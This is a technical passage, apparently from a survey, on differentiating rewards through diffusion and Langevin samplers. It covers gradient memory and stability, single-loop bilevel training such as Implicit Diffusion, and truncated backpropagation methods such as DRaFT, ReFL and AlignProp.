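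A third option is to keep only the final state and reconstruct the others by running the ODE backwards. This loses accuracy because a discretised solver's backward steps do not exactly undo its forward steps. If each forward Euler step multiplies the state by 1.1, the corresponding backward step multiplies it by 0.9, and after 50 steps in each direction we recover only 0.99^50, or about 60%, of the starting value. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, describe an alternative built from invertible coupling layers. Each layer updates one part of the state using only the other part, so subtraction undoes the update exactly. They note that all these memory-saving methods take extra computing time.

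There seems to be little reason to reconstruct an image model's states when storing them takes only 3 MB. DOODL, a noise-optimisation method, was originally built on an invertible sampler, but Clark and colleagues used checkpointing instead when they reimplemented it.

With checkpointing, the peak memory needed to backpropagate through the full chain is roughly that of one step's activations, however long the chain. Recent papers still describe the full chain as impractical. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, call it infeasible to store the activations of a whole rollout at the scale of current models, and Lee and colleagues call the memory requirement prohibitive. Both are right about plain backpropagation, but with checkpointing the remaining difficulties are the computing time and the behaviour of the gradient.

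Models that generate in one to four steps need less computing time. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FewStepRL*, finetuned several such models for images and video, and found that methods using the reward's gradient worked best wherever that gradient existed and didn't take too much computation. Liang and colleagues concentrate on long chains because, they argue, few-step models still produce worse images than many-step ones.

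### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Each backward step multiplies the adjoint state by another Jacobian. Over 50 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step compounds to about 117, and a factor of 0.9 to about 0.005. Since the Jacobians are matrices, the gradient can grow in some directions while it shrinks in others.

Part of the gradient's growth can come from the sampler's formula. Each step of DDIM, the deterministic sampler that Clark and colleagues used, adds a multiple of the current state to a multiple of the network's noise prediction. *ADT* (2025) considers only the state term and calculates that its multiples, over the remaining steps, multiply to 1/α, where α is the weight of the clean image in the noisy state. α is close to zero near the start of sampling. At α = 0.07, for example, this term alone makes the gradient grow about 14-fold.

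The network's contribution can offset this growth. In the Gaussian ODE above, the linear term alone would make the adjoint state grow by a factor of e³, about 20, but the score term cancels this exactly. A trained network is not guaranteed to do so. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that blocking the gradient through the network's input eased the explosion, which suggests that the network was adding to it. In flow samplers, each step multiplies the current state by exactly 1 before adding the network's term, so any growth has to come from the network.

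Even a perfect sampler has very large derivatives for some starting noise. In one dimension, an exact ODE sampler maps each quantile of the noise to the same quantile of the data, because its paths cannot cross. Suppose the data form two equal Gaussian clusters at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.25. The derivative of the final sample with respect to the starting noise, dX_T/dX_0, is about 0.4 for a run that ends at the centre of a cluster and 745 for one that ends exactly halfway between the clusters. About one run in 740 ends within 0.25 of the midpoint, where the derivative is at least 45. Most runs therefore return a weakened gradient to the early steps, and a few return a very large one. A one-step model that reproduced the same map would have the same derivatives, so shortening the chain does not by itself solve the problem.

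Experiments have found both exploding and vanishing gradients. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient norm exploded as they increased K, the number of final steps they differentiated through. In *EasyTune*, Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that the per-step Jacobian of a model that generates human motion from text tended towards zero during finetuning, so the early steps received almost no gradient. The two results are compatible because the product of the per-step Jacobians depends on the network, the data and the noise schedule.

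In both cases the problem is worst at the early steps, which matter a great deal to the result. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off their trained adapters during different parts of the rollout and found that the early steps mainly affected an image's content and the late steps its fine detail.

### What clipping repaired

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold. Clark and colleagues used it in all their experiments and tested thresholds from 0.001 to 1,000 while optimising PickScore, a model of human preferences. When they differentiated through the full chain, the smallest threshold helped substantially and the largest hindered training. The threshold made almost no difference when they differentiated through only the last step.

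The optimiser, AdamW, already divides each update by a running average of the gradient's size, so a gradient that was always 100 times too large would hardly matter. Occasional huge gradients are a more likely cause of the problem, and clipping limits the effect of any one batch. Within a batch, though, a single extreme sample can still outweigh all the others.

A large gap remained after clipping. Clark and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on HPSv2 and measured the following average scores, here multiplied by 100:

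| Model | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, before finetuning | 27.0 |
| Full chain, 50 steps | 30.3 |
| Last step only | 34.7 |

Lee and colleagues point out that the full chain gives an unbiased gradient, unlike the last step alone. The full chain's lower score after the same number of updates is therefore more likely due to noise and instability than to a wrong target. Clark and colleagues also found that beyond about 30 steps, the gradient was nearly at right angles to the one from the last step alone, so the contributions of earlier steps dominated the sum. Clipping can't correct this because it shortens the gradient without changing its direction.

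Prabhudesai and colleagues had a different problem with backpropagating through the full chain, which raised the reward so aggressively that within two epochs their model produced the same image for every prompt. They used a slightly later version of Stable Diffusion and different training settings from Clark and colleagues, and neither paper isolates why the results differed. Full backpropagation seems at least sensitive to tuning. Both groups got better results by stopping the backward pass early, Clark and colleagues after a fixed number of steps and Prabhudesai and colleagues after a random number.

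## Nested loops and single loops

The gradient formulas in the last two sections all use samples from the current model, and every parameter update makes the existing samples slightly out of date. We therefore have to choose how much sampling to do between updates. For Langevin samplers, Marion and colleagues show that one sampling step per update can be enough. Denoising chains need a different arrangement, because a chain that has taken one of, say, fifty steps has not yet produced a sample.

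### Sampling as an inner optimisation problem

Let p_t be the distribution of a Langevin sampler's state at time t, with θ held fixed. Its divergence from equilibrium falls at the rate

d/dt KL(p_t‖π*(θ)) = −E‖∇log p_t(X) − ∇log π*(θ)(X)‖², with X drawn from p_t

The average on the right is the Fisher divergence, the mean squared difference between the two scores. It is zero only when the distributions agree. Langevin dynamics is steepest descent on the KL divergence if we measure the distance between two distributions by how far probability mass has to move to turn one into the other.

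In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, suppose the samples have mean m and variance 1, and the equilibrium has mean θ and variance 1. The KL divergence is then (m − θ)²/2. In continuous time the gap m − θ decays like e^{−t}, so the divergence decays like e^{−2t}.

Training adds an outer problem, which is to choose θ so that the solution of the inner problem has a low loss:

minimise F(p*) over θ, where p* minimises KL(p‖π*(θ)) over p

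This structure, with one optimisation problem inside another, is called bilevel optimisation. A familiar case is hyperparameter tuning, where the inner problem trains a network and the outer problem adjusts a setting such as regularisation strength. Here the inner variable is a distribution, which the algorithm can observe only through samples, rather than a finite list of numbers as in hyperparameter tuning.

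The obvious algorithm is a nested loop. For each parameter update k, it does the following:

1. Start a batch of chains from a fixed initial distribution p₀.
2. Run N sampling steps with the parameters held at θ_k.
3. Estimate the gradient of the loss from the final states.
4. Take one gradient step to get θ_{k+1}.

Each of the K updates requires N sampling steps, for a total of KN. Much of this work is repeated, because the chains restart from p₀ each time even though a small update barely changes the equilibrium. Marion and colleagues add that nested loops are poorly suited to GPUs and similar hardware.

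### One sampling step per update

Implicit Diffusion, the method of Marion and colleagues, removes the inner loop and never restarts the chains. It keeps n chains throughout training and alternates two lines:

X_{k+1}^i = X_k^i − γ∇V(X_k^i, θ_k) + √(2γ) ξ_k^i, for i = 1, …, n

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η Cov_n[R(X_k), ∇θV(X_k, θ_k)]

The top line moves every chain one step towards the equilibrium for θ_k. The bottom line puts the current states into the covariance formula, as if the chains had already reached that equilibrium. Cov_n is the covariance across the n chains, and η is the learning rate. To fit data instead of a reward, we replace the covariance with the data-fitting gradient. After K iterations the algorithm returns the trained parameters and n approximate samples from the trained model.

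The gradient estimate is biased because the chains lag behind θ as it changes. The method relies on this lag staying small, which requires θ to change slowly compared with how fast the chains settle. Analyses of such algorithms call this a two-timescale regime.

The Gaussian example shows how slow is slow enough. The potential is (x − θ)²/2, the reward is −(x − a)², and we hold the variance of the samples at 1. For samples with mean m, the covariance formula returns 2(m − a), so the two lines become

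m ← m − γ(m − θ)

θ ← θ − 2η(m − a)

The update to θ depends on where the samples are now and not on where they are heading. Both errors, m − a and θ − a, are combinations of two terms that each step multiplies by 1 + s, where s solves s² + γs + 2ηγ = 0:

s = (−γ ± √(γ² − 8ηγ))/2

If η is at most γ/8, both solutions are real and θ approaches a without oscillating. Above γ/8, the solutions are complex and θ oscillates, because it keeps moving in the same direction until the samples have crossed a and so overshoots. The error decays fastest in the long run at η = γ/8, where each step multiplies it by about 1 − γ/2. Above γ/8, the factor is √(1 − γ + 2ηγ), which rises with η and reaches 1 at η = 1/2.

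With γ = 0.1, and with m and θ starting together at some distance from a, the results are:

| Learning rate η | Path of θ | Steps until θ stays within 1% of the starting distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Steady approach | 2,254 |
| 0.0125 (γ/8) | Steady approach | 118 |
| 0.1 | First overshoots by 79% of the starting distance | 113 |
| 0.5 | Oscillates with constant amplitude | Never |

Raising the learning rate from γ/8 to γ gains almost nothing and produces a large overshoot. In a realistic model, the speed that matters is that of the sampler's slowest movement, usually the exchange of samples between separate wells of the potential. A learning rate safe within one well can therefore be much too high for the balance between wells.

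This example alone does not show that the single loop needs less computation. A nested loop at η = 0.0125 needs 182 updates to get within 1%. If it runs 44 sampling steps per update, enough to remove 99% of an initial error in m, it takes about 8,000 sampling steps in total. But with an accurate gradient it can also use η = 0.5, which reaches a in a single update. Such a large step works because the loss is exactly quadratic and the gradient has no noise. When training has to take many small steps anyway, bringing the chains to equilibrium before each one is mostly wasted computation.

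### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Marion and colleagues analyse the single loop first in continuous time:

dX_t = −∇V(X_t, θ_t) dt + √2 dB_t

dθ_t = −ε_t Γ(p_t, θ_t) dt

Γ(p, θ) is the gradient formula evaluated on samples from p, and ε_t is the speed of θ relative to the sampler. In the Gaussian example this ratio is η/γ, and oscillation starts when it exceeds 1/8. If ε_t = min(1, 1/√t), then after training for time S

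(1/S) ∫₀^S ‖∇ℓ(θ_t)‖² dt ≤ c (ln S)²/√S

for some constant c. The average squared gradient therefore tends to zero. The theorem does not promise a global minimum, since it doesn't assume that the loss is convex.

The main assumption is a log-Sobolev inequality, which says that for some μ > 0, every distribution p and every θ that training visits,

KL(p‖π*(θ)) ≤ (1/2μ) × the Fisher divergence between p and π*(θ)

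When θ is fixed, this condition and the descent formula above make the KL divergence shrink at least as fast as e^{−2μt}. The Gaussian example satisfies the condition with μ = 1. Strongly convex potentials also satisfy it, as do bounded perturbations of them, so the potential can have several wells. However, Marion and colleagues note that the constant gets worse as the components of a Gaussian mixture move apart.

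The theorem also assumes that the reward and ∇θV are bounded. The Gaussian example does not satisfy this condition, because its ∇θV is θ − x, which is unbounded in x. The mixture with adjustable weights satisfies it, because each component of its ∇θV is a difference between two probabilities. Γ uses the exact distribution p_t, as if there were infinitely many chains. With a finite batch, θ moves randomly, and Marion and colleagues leave that case to future work.

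The proof starts from the fact that θ would follow exact gradient descent if the samples were always at equilibrium. Their departure from equilibrium changes the rate at which the loss falls:

dℓ/dt ≤ −(ε_t/2)‖∇ℓ(θ_t)‖² + (ε_t κ²/2) KL(p_t‖π*(θ_t))

where κ measures how sensitive Γ is to errors in the distribution. The rest of the proof bounds the KL divergence. For the discrete algorithm, with step size γ_k and speed ratio ε_k, the bound is

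KL(p_k‖π*(θ_k)) ≤ KL(p₀‖π*(θ₀)) e^{−μγ_k k/2} + 16L²dγ_k/μ + 12C²ε_k/μ

Here d is the dimension of the samples, L bounds how fast ∇ₓV changes with x, and C bounds ∇θV and Γ. The exponential term is the remaining initial mismatch. The term in γ_k is the error from the sampler's finite steps. The term in ε_k arises because changes in θ move the target while the chains are still approaching it.

Both γ_k and ε_k therefore have to shrink during training, but not too quickly. Each update moves θ by a distance proportional to γ_kε_k, and the sum of these products has to keep growing for θ to reach a distant optimum. The proof uses schedules proportional to k^{−1/3}, so the sum grows like K^{1/3}, and the average squared gradient after K updates is at most a constant times ln K/K^{1/3}. Marion and colleagues state the theorem with 1/√k for both schedules. This does not give the stated rate, because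 the products are then proportional to 1/k, their sum grows only like ln K, and the proof's bound never falls below a constant.

Even the correct rate is slow. Ignoring the logarithm, reducing the average squared gradient tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps. But the bound is probably pessimistic. In the Gaussian example, the divergence caused by the moving target is proportional to ε², while the proof allows it to be proportional to ε.

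### The six-Gaussian experiment

Marion and colleagues tested the single loop on their six-Gaussian mixture, with the discontinuous reward. The starting weights alternated between about 24% and 9%. They ran 1,000 chains for 5,000 steps, repeated everything ten times, and compared three ways of training the weights:

- the single loop, with one sampling step per update
- a nested loop with N sampling steps per update, for several values of N up to 100
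- unrolling, which also ran N sampling steps but then differentiated through only the last one

They judged the methods by the average reward of the samples and by the samples' log-likelihood under the trained model. The results appear only as plots. Measured by the number of updates, the nested loop was barely better than the single loop, although its gradients were less biased. Measured by the number of sampling steps, the single loop was far ahead, and N = 1 was the best choice for a fixed budget. (The nested loop in this comparison must have kept its chains from one update to the next, since they say that N = 1 makes it identical to the single loop. Their printed algorithm restarts the chains.)

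The single loop progressed unevenly. During the first hundred steps or so, θ hardly moved and the chains approached the equilibrium of the starting weights. Between steps 1,000 and 2,500, the chains moved towards a different distribution as the weights changed, and then settled near the final one. This is the pattern to expect from the two-timescale design.

Unrolling was much slower, even with a much larger learning rate to compensate for the small last-step gradient. The potential suggests that this is because the weights affect a sampling step only where neighbouring Gaussians overlap, so a sample near the centre of one Gaussian has almost no influence on the gradient. The covariance formula uses every sample because it compares the rewards of whole groups. The last step is far more informative in image models such as Clark and colleagues'.

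The count of sampling steps leaves out the computation needed to evaluate the reward. For the same number of sampling steps, the single loop evaluates the reward 100 times as often as a nested loop with N = 100. This makes no difference when the reward is a simple formula in two dimensions, but it could reverse the ranking if the reward were a large neural network or a slow simulation.

### A queue for samplers of fixed length

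Only the last state of an N-step denoising chain is a sample, so alternating one denoising step with one update would produce a usable gradient only once every N steps.

Marion and colleagues get round this with a queue of partly finished batches. In the simplest version the queue has as many places as the sampler has steps, M = N, and each update does the following:

1. Put a fresh batch of Gaussian noise at the start of the queue.
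2. Advance every batch by one denoising step, using the current parameters θ_k.
3. Take the finished batch from the end of the queue and compute the reward gradient on it.
4. Update the parameters.

Step 2 runs in parallel. The network takes the noise level as an input, so one large call can process batches at many noise levels. Each update produces a finished batch and takes as long as one denoising step instead of N.

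The queue does not reduce total computation, because each update still needs the network evaluations for N denoising steps. It saves time only if the hardware has spare capacity, and it must hold M batches in memory at once. A nested loop could use the same capacity for a batch N times larger, which would give fewer updates with less noise in each.

Computing the gradient also limits the saving. The adjoint equations have to run backwards through the whole rollout, which in the basic version for ODE samplers still takes N sequential steps at every update. By the count in the previous section, generating the samples is only about a quarter of the work in an update with checkpointing. Marion and colleagues therefore also describe a version with a second queue that advances the adjoint states in parallel too.

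Each sample from the queue also comes from M successive versions of the model. A batch that finishes at update k took its first step with θ_{k−M} and its last with θ_{k−1}. If the backward pass retraces the path using θ_k, it follows a slightly different path from the one that produced the sample. Both errors are small when θ changes little over M updates, which is the same requirement as before.

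The pseudocode for denoising models starts with pure noise in every place in the queue, so the first few batches to come out have skipped most of their denoising steps. A variant in the appendix avoids this by building up the queue first and leaving θ unchanged until a fully denoised batch comes out.

For N sampling steps, a queue with M places advances each batch N/M steps per update. A shorter queue is a compromise between the nested loop (M = 1) and the full queue (M = N).

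### What is proved about the queue

The theory for denoising chains covers one case, the one-dimensional Gaussian denoiser from the previous section, trained towards a target a. Marion and colleagues treat the queue in continuous time, so that training and sampling share one clock. Nothing happens to θ until the queue is full at time T. From then on, batches that finish at time t have mean

2 ∫₀ᵀ θ_{t−τ} e^{−2τ} dτ

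In this formula, the parameters from a time τ ago have weight 2e^{−2τ}, so the recent values, which the late denoising steps use, dominate.

With learning rate η (absorbing a factor of 2), θ moves at a rate −η times the distance between this mean and a, apart from a factor very close to 1. Marion and colleagues conclude that at time 2T the remaining error is of order e^{−T}, and they state no condition on η. Their own equations do require one. The error decays at rates given by

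s = −1 ± √(1 − 2η)

For η above 1/2, both solutions have real part −1 and the e^{−T} rate holds. For smaller η, one solution is closer to zero. When η is small, that solution is roughly −η and the error is of order e^{−ηT}. At T = 10, a learning rate of 1 leaves less than 0.005% of the initial error, while a learning rate of 0.1 leaves about 35%. θ also starts to oscillate at η = 1/2, a threshold like γ/8 in the Langevin example.

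### Finetuning image models with the queue

Marion and colleagues also finetuned three pretrained image models. They differentiated through the SDE sampler with the adjoint method and penalised departures from the base model with a path KL term.

| | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | LSUN (bedrooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.5 million | 53.2 million | 53.2 million |
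| Reward | Average brightness | Red minus the average of the other channels | Same as CIFAR-10 |
| Sampling steps N | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Queue length M | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Training time | 4 hours on a TPUv2 | 9 hours on a TPUv3 | 9 hours on a TPUv3 |

These queues are short. Each batch advances 16 denoising steps between parameter updates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 32 on LSUN, so a finished sample mixes only four versions of the parameters on the first two datasets and two on LSUN. The runs are therefore closer to a nested loop than to the single loop in the theory.

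As the rewards moved in the intended direction, the finetuned model diverged further from the base model. The learning rate strongly affected both the rewards and the divergence. On MNIST, rewarding brightness made the digits thicker rather than turning the background grey. Finetuning did not use the original training images, so any of their structure that the model kept came from its pretrained weights and the penalty.

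At the highest reward weight, the samples eventually lost their resemblance to the original data. Marion and colleagues also saw some mode collapse, meaning the samples became less varied. The collapse was more pronounced on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and they suggest this may be because the CIFAR-10 model uses class labels.

These experiments show that gradients from mixed-parameter samples can finetune a model of moderate size. The image runs do not compare the queue with complete rollouts, so they do not show whether it is faster or better. The rewards are also unusually easy, since brightness and redness are linear in the pixels and so have the same gradient for every image. A scorer trained on human preferences is a much harder test.

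### Earlier single-loop methods

Carrying chains over from one parameter update to the next is an old idea. Contrastive divergence, a method for training energy-based models, restarts its chains at the data before every update and runs them for only a few steps. Persistent contrastive divergence, which Tijmen Tieleman introduced in 2008 for a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, continues the chains from where they stopped. If we use the single loop to fit data, we get persistent contrastive divergence with Langevin steps in place of the Boltzmann machine's discrete sampling steps.

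Statisticians developed a similar method for choosing parameters in Bayesian models. In 2021, De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues studied stochastic optimisation with unadjusted Langevin sampling, which omits the accept-or-reject step that would correct the sampler's discretisation error. They mainly used it to set a model's parameters by maximising the probability of the observed data. The gradient is then an average over a distribution that depends on those parameters, and Langevin chains estimate this average as the parameters change.

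Marion and colleagues describe the results of this line of work as covering gradients that are plain averages over the samples. For such gradients, convergence to a point with zero gradient is known under mild conditions. The framework of Marion and colleagues allows other functions of the distribution, such as the covariance in the reward gradient, which contains a product of two averages. Wang and Sirignano's forward propagation algorithm also uses a single loop.

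The other starting point was bilevel optimisation with ordinary vectors, where several single-loop algorithms already existed. The closest, by Dagréou and colleagues in 2022, assumes that the inner problem is strongly convex and has a faster guaranteed convergence rate.

### Many inner problems at once

Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, applied the single loop to training classifiers that withstand small changes in their inputs. The classifier minimises its loss on the worst distribution near the training data. For each training example x_i, the worst-case distribution has density proportional to

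exp((f_θ(z) − (λ/2)‖z − x_i‖²)/(λε))

where f_θ is the classifier's loss, λ is the penalty for moving away from x_i, and ε controls how spread out the distribution is. This is a Gaussian centred on x_i, tilted towards inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Langevin steps can sample from it, and the gradient for the classifier is the average of ∇θf_θ(z) over the samples. No covariance term appears, because the worst-case distribution already maximises the penalised objective, so a small change in it has no first-order effect.

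There is now one inner problem for every training example. The single-loop algorithm stores a chain for each problem, but at every update it takes one Langevin step on only a random minibatch of the chains. It also averages the gradient over successive updates to reduce noise.

The proven bounds show no advantage for this algorithm over a double loop. Wang proves that the double loop needs on the order of ϱ^{−6} gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, to reduce the size of the gradient to ϱ. The theorem for the single loop has the same ϱ^{−6}, multiplied by the number of training examples divided by the minibatch size, although the paper's introduction gives the rate as ϱ^{−4}. Marion and colleagues' rate of K^{−1/3} for the squared gradient also corresponds to ϱ^{−6} steps. Wang suspects that the discretisation error and a conservative bound on the KL divergence both contribute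 to the gap between ϱ^{−6} and ϱ^{−4}, the best possible rate for general problems of this kind. Wang's analysis also assumes infinitely many chains.

On MNIST, the trained classifiers resisted attacks better than those from a related method without the added noise, at every attack strength. The result on CIFAR-10 depended strongly on ε. The method improved on the baseline at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 1 accuracy on unaltered images fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The experiments did not compare the speed of the single and double loops.

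### Avoiding the derivative of the sampler

Other researchers kept the bilevel formulation but replaced the gradient through the sampler. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *A First-order Generative Bilevel Optimization Framework for Diffusion Models*, object that backpropagating through a pretrained model takes too much computation and memory. They convert the bilevel problem into a penalised one:

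minimise f(x, p) + c (g(x, p) − min g(x, ·))

Here x is a setting of the diffusion model, p is a distribution, f is the outer objective and g is the inner one. The bracketed term is zero when p solves the inner problem and positive otherwise. For a large penalty c, the gradient with respect to x approximates the true gradient with an error of order 1/c. Computing this approximation requires solving both the inner problem and the penalised problem, but it uses only first derivatives and does not require differentiating the solution.

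They used this to choose the strength β of the KL penalty in reward optimisation. The inner problem maximises one reward subject to the penalty, and the outer problem adjusts β to maximise another reward. Because both inner solutions are tilted versions of the base model, one set of base-model samples is enough to estimate the gradient for every β. Their formula is accurate for strong penalties but not for weak ones. For example, when both rewards are the same score, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and c is large, the formula exceeds the exact derivative by 18% at β = 1 and by a factor of about 1,100 at β = 0.1.

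In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the inner reward was an image classifier with a randomly initialised output layer. The outer reward was the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption. The bilevel method reached a CLIP score of 39.5 in 3.4 hours. A grid search reached 31.7 in the same time, and optimising a weighted sum of the two rewards reached 36.5 in 4.3 hours.

Xiao and colleagues also tuned the noise schedule of a small MNIST model while training it. A schedule with four parameters gave a Fréchet Inception Distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones; lower is better) of 65.4 after 3.9 hours. Bayesian search, which trained a separate model for each schedule it tried, reached 67.2 after 26.9 hours. Alternating between the two levels saved much time here, but the outer problem had only four unknowns, so Xiao and colleagues could estimate part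 of its gradient by perturbing the parameters slightly and sampling again. That approach gives very noisy gradients for the millions of weights in a network.

In *Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression*, Chen, Nitanda and colleagues (2025) used a similar penalty for a problem in causal statistics whose outer variable is also a distribution. They rejected implicit differentiation because it needs hard-to-compute second derivatives over distributions. Their algorithm provably converges to the global optimum, but it uses a double loop rather than a single one.

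Discrete diffusion models, which generate sequences of symbols, also fit the bilevel form. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that a fixed-length sampler can have a counterpart that runs indefinitely and converges to the same output distribution. Running some steps of this second process after the usual denoising steps can therefore bring the samples closer to that distribution.

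### Complete rollouts in place of the queue

*Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference Under Simulator Misspecification* (Zaballa and Hui, 2026) builds directly on Implicit Diffusion but drops the queue. The paper is about simulation-based inference, in which scientists estimate a simulator's hidden parameters from real measurements. A diffusion model that learns to imitate the simulator also reproduces its errors. The paper corrects these errors by finetuning the model on real data. The reward is the negative squared error between generated and measured responses, combined with a path KL penalty.

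They kept the gradient through the SDE sampler and the penalty from Marion and colleagues. Instead of using the queue, they ran each rollout from start to finish with fixed parameters and backpropagated through it with checkpointing. They wanted each update to correspond to a complete rollout under a single experimental condition. This takes more computing time but avoids the queue's mixture of old parameters, and it makes their gradient the same in principle as that of Clark and colleagues' full-chain method.

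The main application was a model of cell signalling with 60 shared parameters and 940 measurements. In one test with a single random seed, finetuning reduced the median distance between predicted and measured responses from 194 to 15. In another test, with different sampling settings and three seeds, the distance started at 11.1 and fell only to 10.4.

In a small artificial problem with a known answer, the simulator was wrong in one region of the experimental conditions and right elsewhere. Finetuning reduced the error in the faulty region from 0.45 to 0.30, but raised it from 0.05 to 0.26 where the simulator had been correct. Zaballa and Hui propose using a separate penalty strength for each experimental condition to remedy this, but they have not yet tested it.

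## Shortened and approximate backward passes

The exact gradient of a long denoising chain is slow to compute and often unstable, so most methods that backpropagate a reward keep only part of the chain rule. In the two-step flow sampler from the previous section, the exact gradient has a direct term for each step and a nested term that contains the Jacobian ∂ₓv. Stopping the backward pass after the last sampling step keeps only that step's direct term. Treating the state that enters each network call as a constant keeps both direct terms and drops the nested one. Other methods keep the nested term but shrink it, or build a shorter chain and differentiate that one exactly.

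### Stopping the gradient near the end

A stop-gradient operation leaves a value unchanged in the forward calculation but makes automatic differentiation treat it as a constant. Clark and colleagues use it to write several methods as one algorithm. For a sampler with N steps, each update does the following:

1. Choose K, the number of final steps to differentiate. Full DRaFT uses K = N, DRaFT-K uses a fixed K, DRaFT-LV uses K = 1, and ReFL draws K at random between 1 and some limit m.
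2. Draw a prompt and starting noise, run the sampler as far as X_{N−K}, and stop the gradient there.
3. Run the remaining K steps to get the finished sample. ReFL skips them and predicts the finished sample from X_{N−K} in one step.
4. Compute the reward and its gradient with respect to θ.
5. In DRaFT-LV only, add a little fresh noise to the finished sample n times, denoise each copy in one step, and add the copies' reward gradients to the total.
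6. Move θ in the direction that raises the reward. (The printed pseudocode subtracts the gradient, which would lower it.)

ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning) came first, in 2023. For a flow model, its one-step prediction from time t_k is X_k + (1 − t_k)v(X_k, t_k), which estimates the average finished sample reachable from X_k. Early in a rollout this average is blurry and unlike the reward model's training data, so ReFL predicts only from one of the last m steps. Clark and colleagues set m = 20 for a 50-step sampler. ReFL keeps a single direct term of the gradient, (1 − t_k)∂_θv(X_k), and evaluates the reward's gradient at the prediction instead of at a finished sample. With m = 1, it is identical to DRaFT-1.

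DRaFT-K keeps every term that involves only the last K steps, including the Jacobians between them. It takes much less compute than the full chain. A full-chain update with checkpointing takes the equivalent of 200 forward passes by the count in the previous section, while K = 1 takes 52, including 50 to generate the image.

DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") keeps the same terms as DRaFT-1 but averages out some of the noise in them. With n = 2, the two extra copies add about six forward passes, which is consistent with the 10% overhead that Clark and colleagues report. The model learned about twice as fast. Each copy needs its own reward gradient, which could take a lot of compute with a large reward model. A version that saved compute by reusing one reward gradient for all the copies was unstable and did not learn well.

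### The DRaFT experiments

These experiments date from 2023 and use Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 sampling steps. In one of them, the reward was a classifier that rates an image's aesthetic quality from 1 to 10, and the prompts were 45 common animals. The comparison was with DDPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses only the reward's values. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward evaluations, and Clark and colleagues report that their methods maximised this reward more than 200 times faster. (The DDPO figures came from its developers, because the published ones contained a bug.)

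Prabhudesai and colleagues found a smaller but still large advantage for their own gradient method, AlignProp. On the same four GPUs, it reached an HPSv2 score of 28 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

For HPSv2, Clark and colleagues also tested values of K between the last step and the full chain:

| Method | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0 |
| DRaFT-50 (full chain) | 30.3 |
| DRaFT-30 | 31.2 |
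| DRaFT-10 | 34.3 |
| DRaFT-5 | 35.0 |
| DRaFT-1 | 34.7 |
| ReFL | 34.3 |
| DRaFT-LV | 35.4 |

The scores for K = 1, 5 and 10 are within a point of one another, but they drop sharply between K = 10 and K = 30. Results with the aesthetic reward also got worse beyond K = 10. Clark and colleagues preferred K = 1 because it gave the best results for the computation used, but the choice was close, since K = 5 scored slightly higher and needs only 60 to 65 forward passes per update by the same count.

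Training on the last step alone works even though that step makes only a small change to a nearly finished image. To find out where the improvement came from, Clark and colleagues switched the trained adapters on for only the last M steps. The images changed substantially only when M was at least 10 to 20, far more than the one step that had received a gradient. When they switched the adapters on for only the first M steps instead, they found that the early steps also mattered. The likely reason is that one network performs all 50 steps with the same weights, so what it learns on nearly clean images carries over to noisier ones.

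### The bias of truncation

Truncation removes some terms of the gradient and leaves the rest exact. Carry-over between steps makes up for part of the loss, but only for parameters that all the steps share. Clark and colleagues also used the full chain to learn a separate guidance weight for each of the 50 steps, a number that sets how strongly the step follows the prompt. A backward pass through the last K steps would give the first 50 − K of these weights a gradient of zero, and they would never move. (Learning them did not help much at large scale.)

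When sampling steps share parameters, the gradient through the last step alone can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the early steps set a sample's layout to θ, and the last step sets its detail to the same parameter θ. If the reward is −(layout − 1)² − (detail + 1)², the best choice is θ = 0, with a reward of −2. Last-step training uses only the gradient through the detail, so it moves θ to −1, where the reward is −4.

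AlignProp tries to reduce this bias by drawing K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite a 2017 result of Tallec and Ollivier that random truncation lengths can mitigate the bias. Randomness alone does not remove it, because the backward pass almost always reaches the last step, reaches the middle of the chain half the time, and hardly ever reaches the first step. The average gradient therefore still gives late steps more weight, though the imbalance is smaller than in DRaFT-1. Dividing each step's contribution by the probability of reaching it would correct this, but it would also multiply the earliest contributions, and their noise, by about fifty. The update that Prabhudesai and colleagues print does not include this correction.

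Another way to give every sampling step a gradient is to train a second network, a critic, to predict the final reward from an intermediate state. Each step then gets its gradient from the critic, without backpropagation through the later steps. Clark and colleagues found that this worked better than backpropagating through the full chain but not as well as their truncated variants. The critic's predictions were poor for the noisiest states.

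### Detaching the network's inputs

DRTune, the method in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trains early steps without passing the gradient through the later network calls. It writes a sampling step as

X_{k+1} = a_k X_k + b_k ε_θ(sg(X_k)) + c_k ξ_k

where ε_θ is the network's noise prediction, sg is the stop-gradient operation, ξ_k is fresh noise, and the sampler fixes the coefficients a_k, b_k and c_k. The step's Jacobian is now just the number a_k, and the gradient becomes

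dR/dθ ≈ Σ_{k∈S} (a_{N−1} ⋯ a_{k+1}) b_k ∇R(X_N)ᵀ ∂_θε_θ(X_k)

S is the set of steps to train. Steps outside S need no backward pass, so the extra computation depends on the size of S, not on how early those steps occur. DRTune trains K equally spaced steps with a random offset. It also uses ReFL's early stop, so it applies the reward to a one-step prediction.

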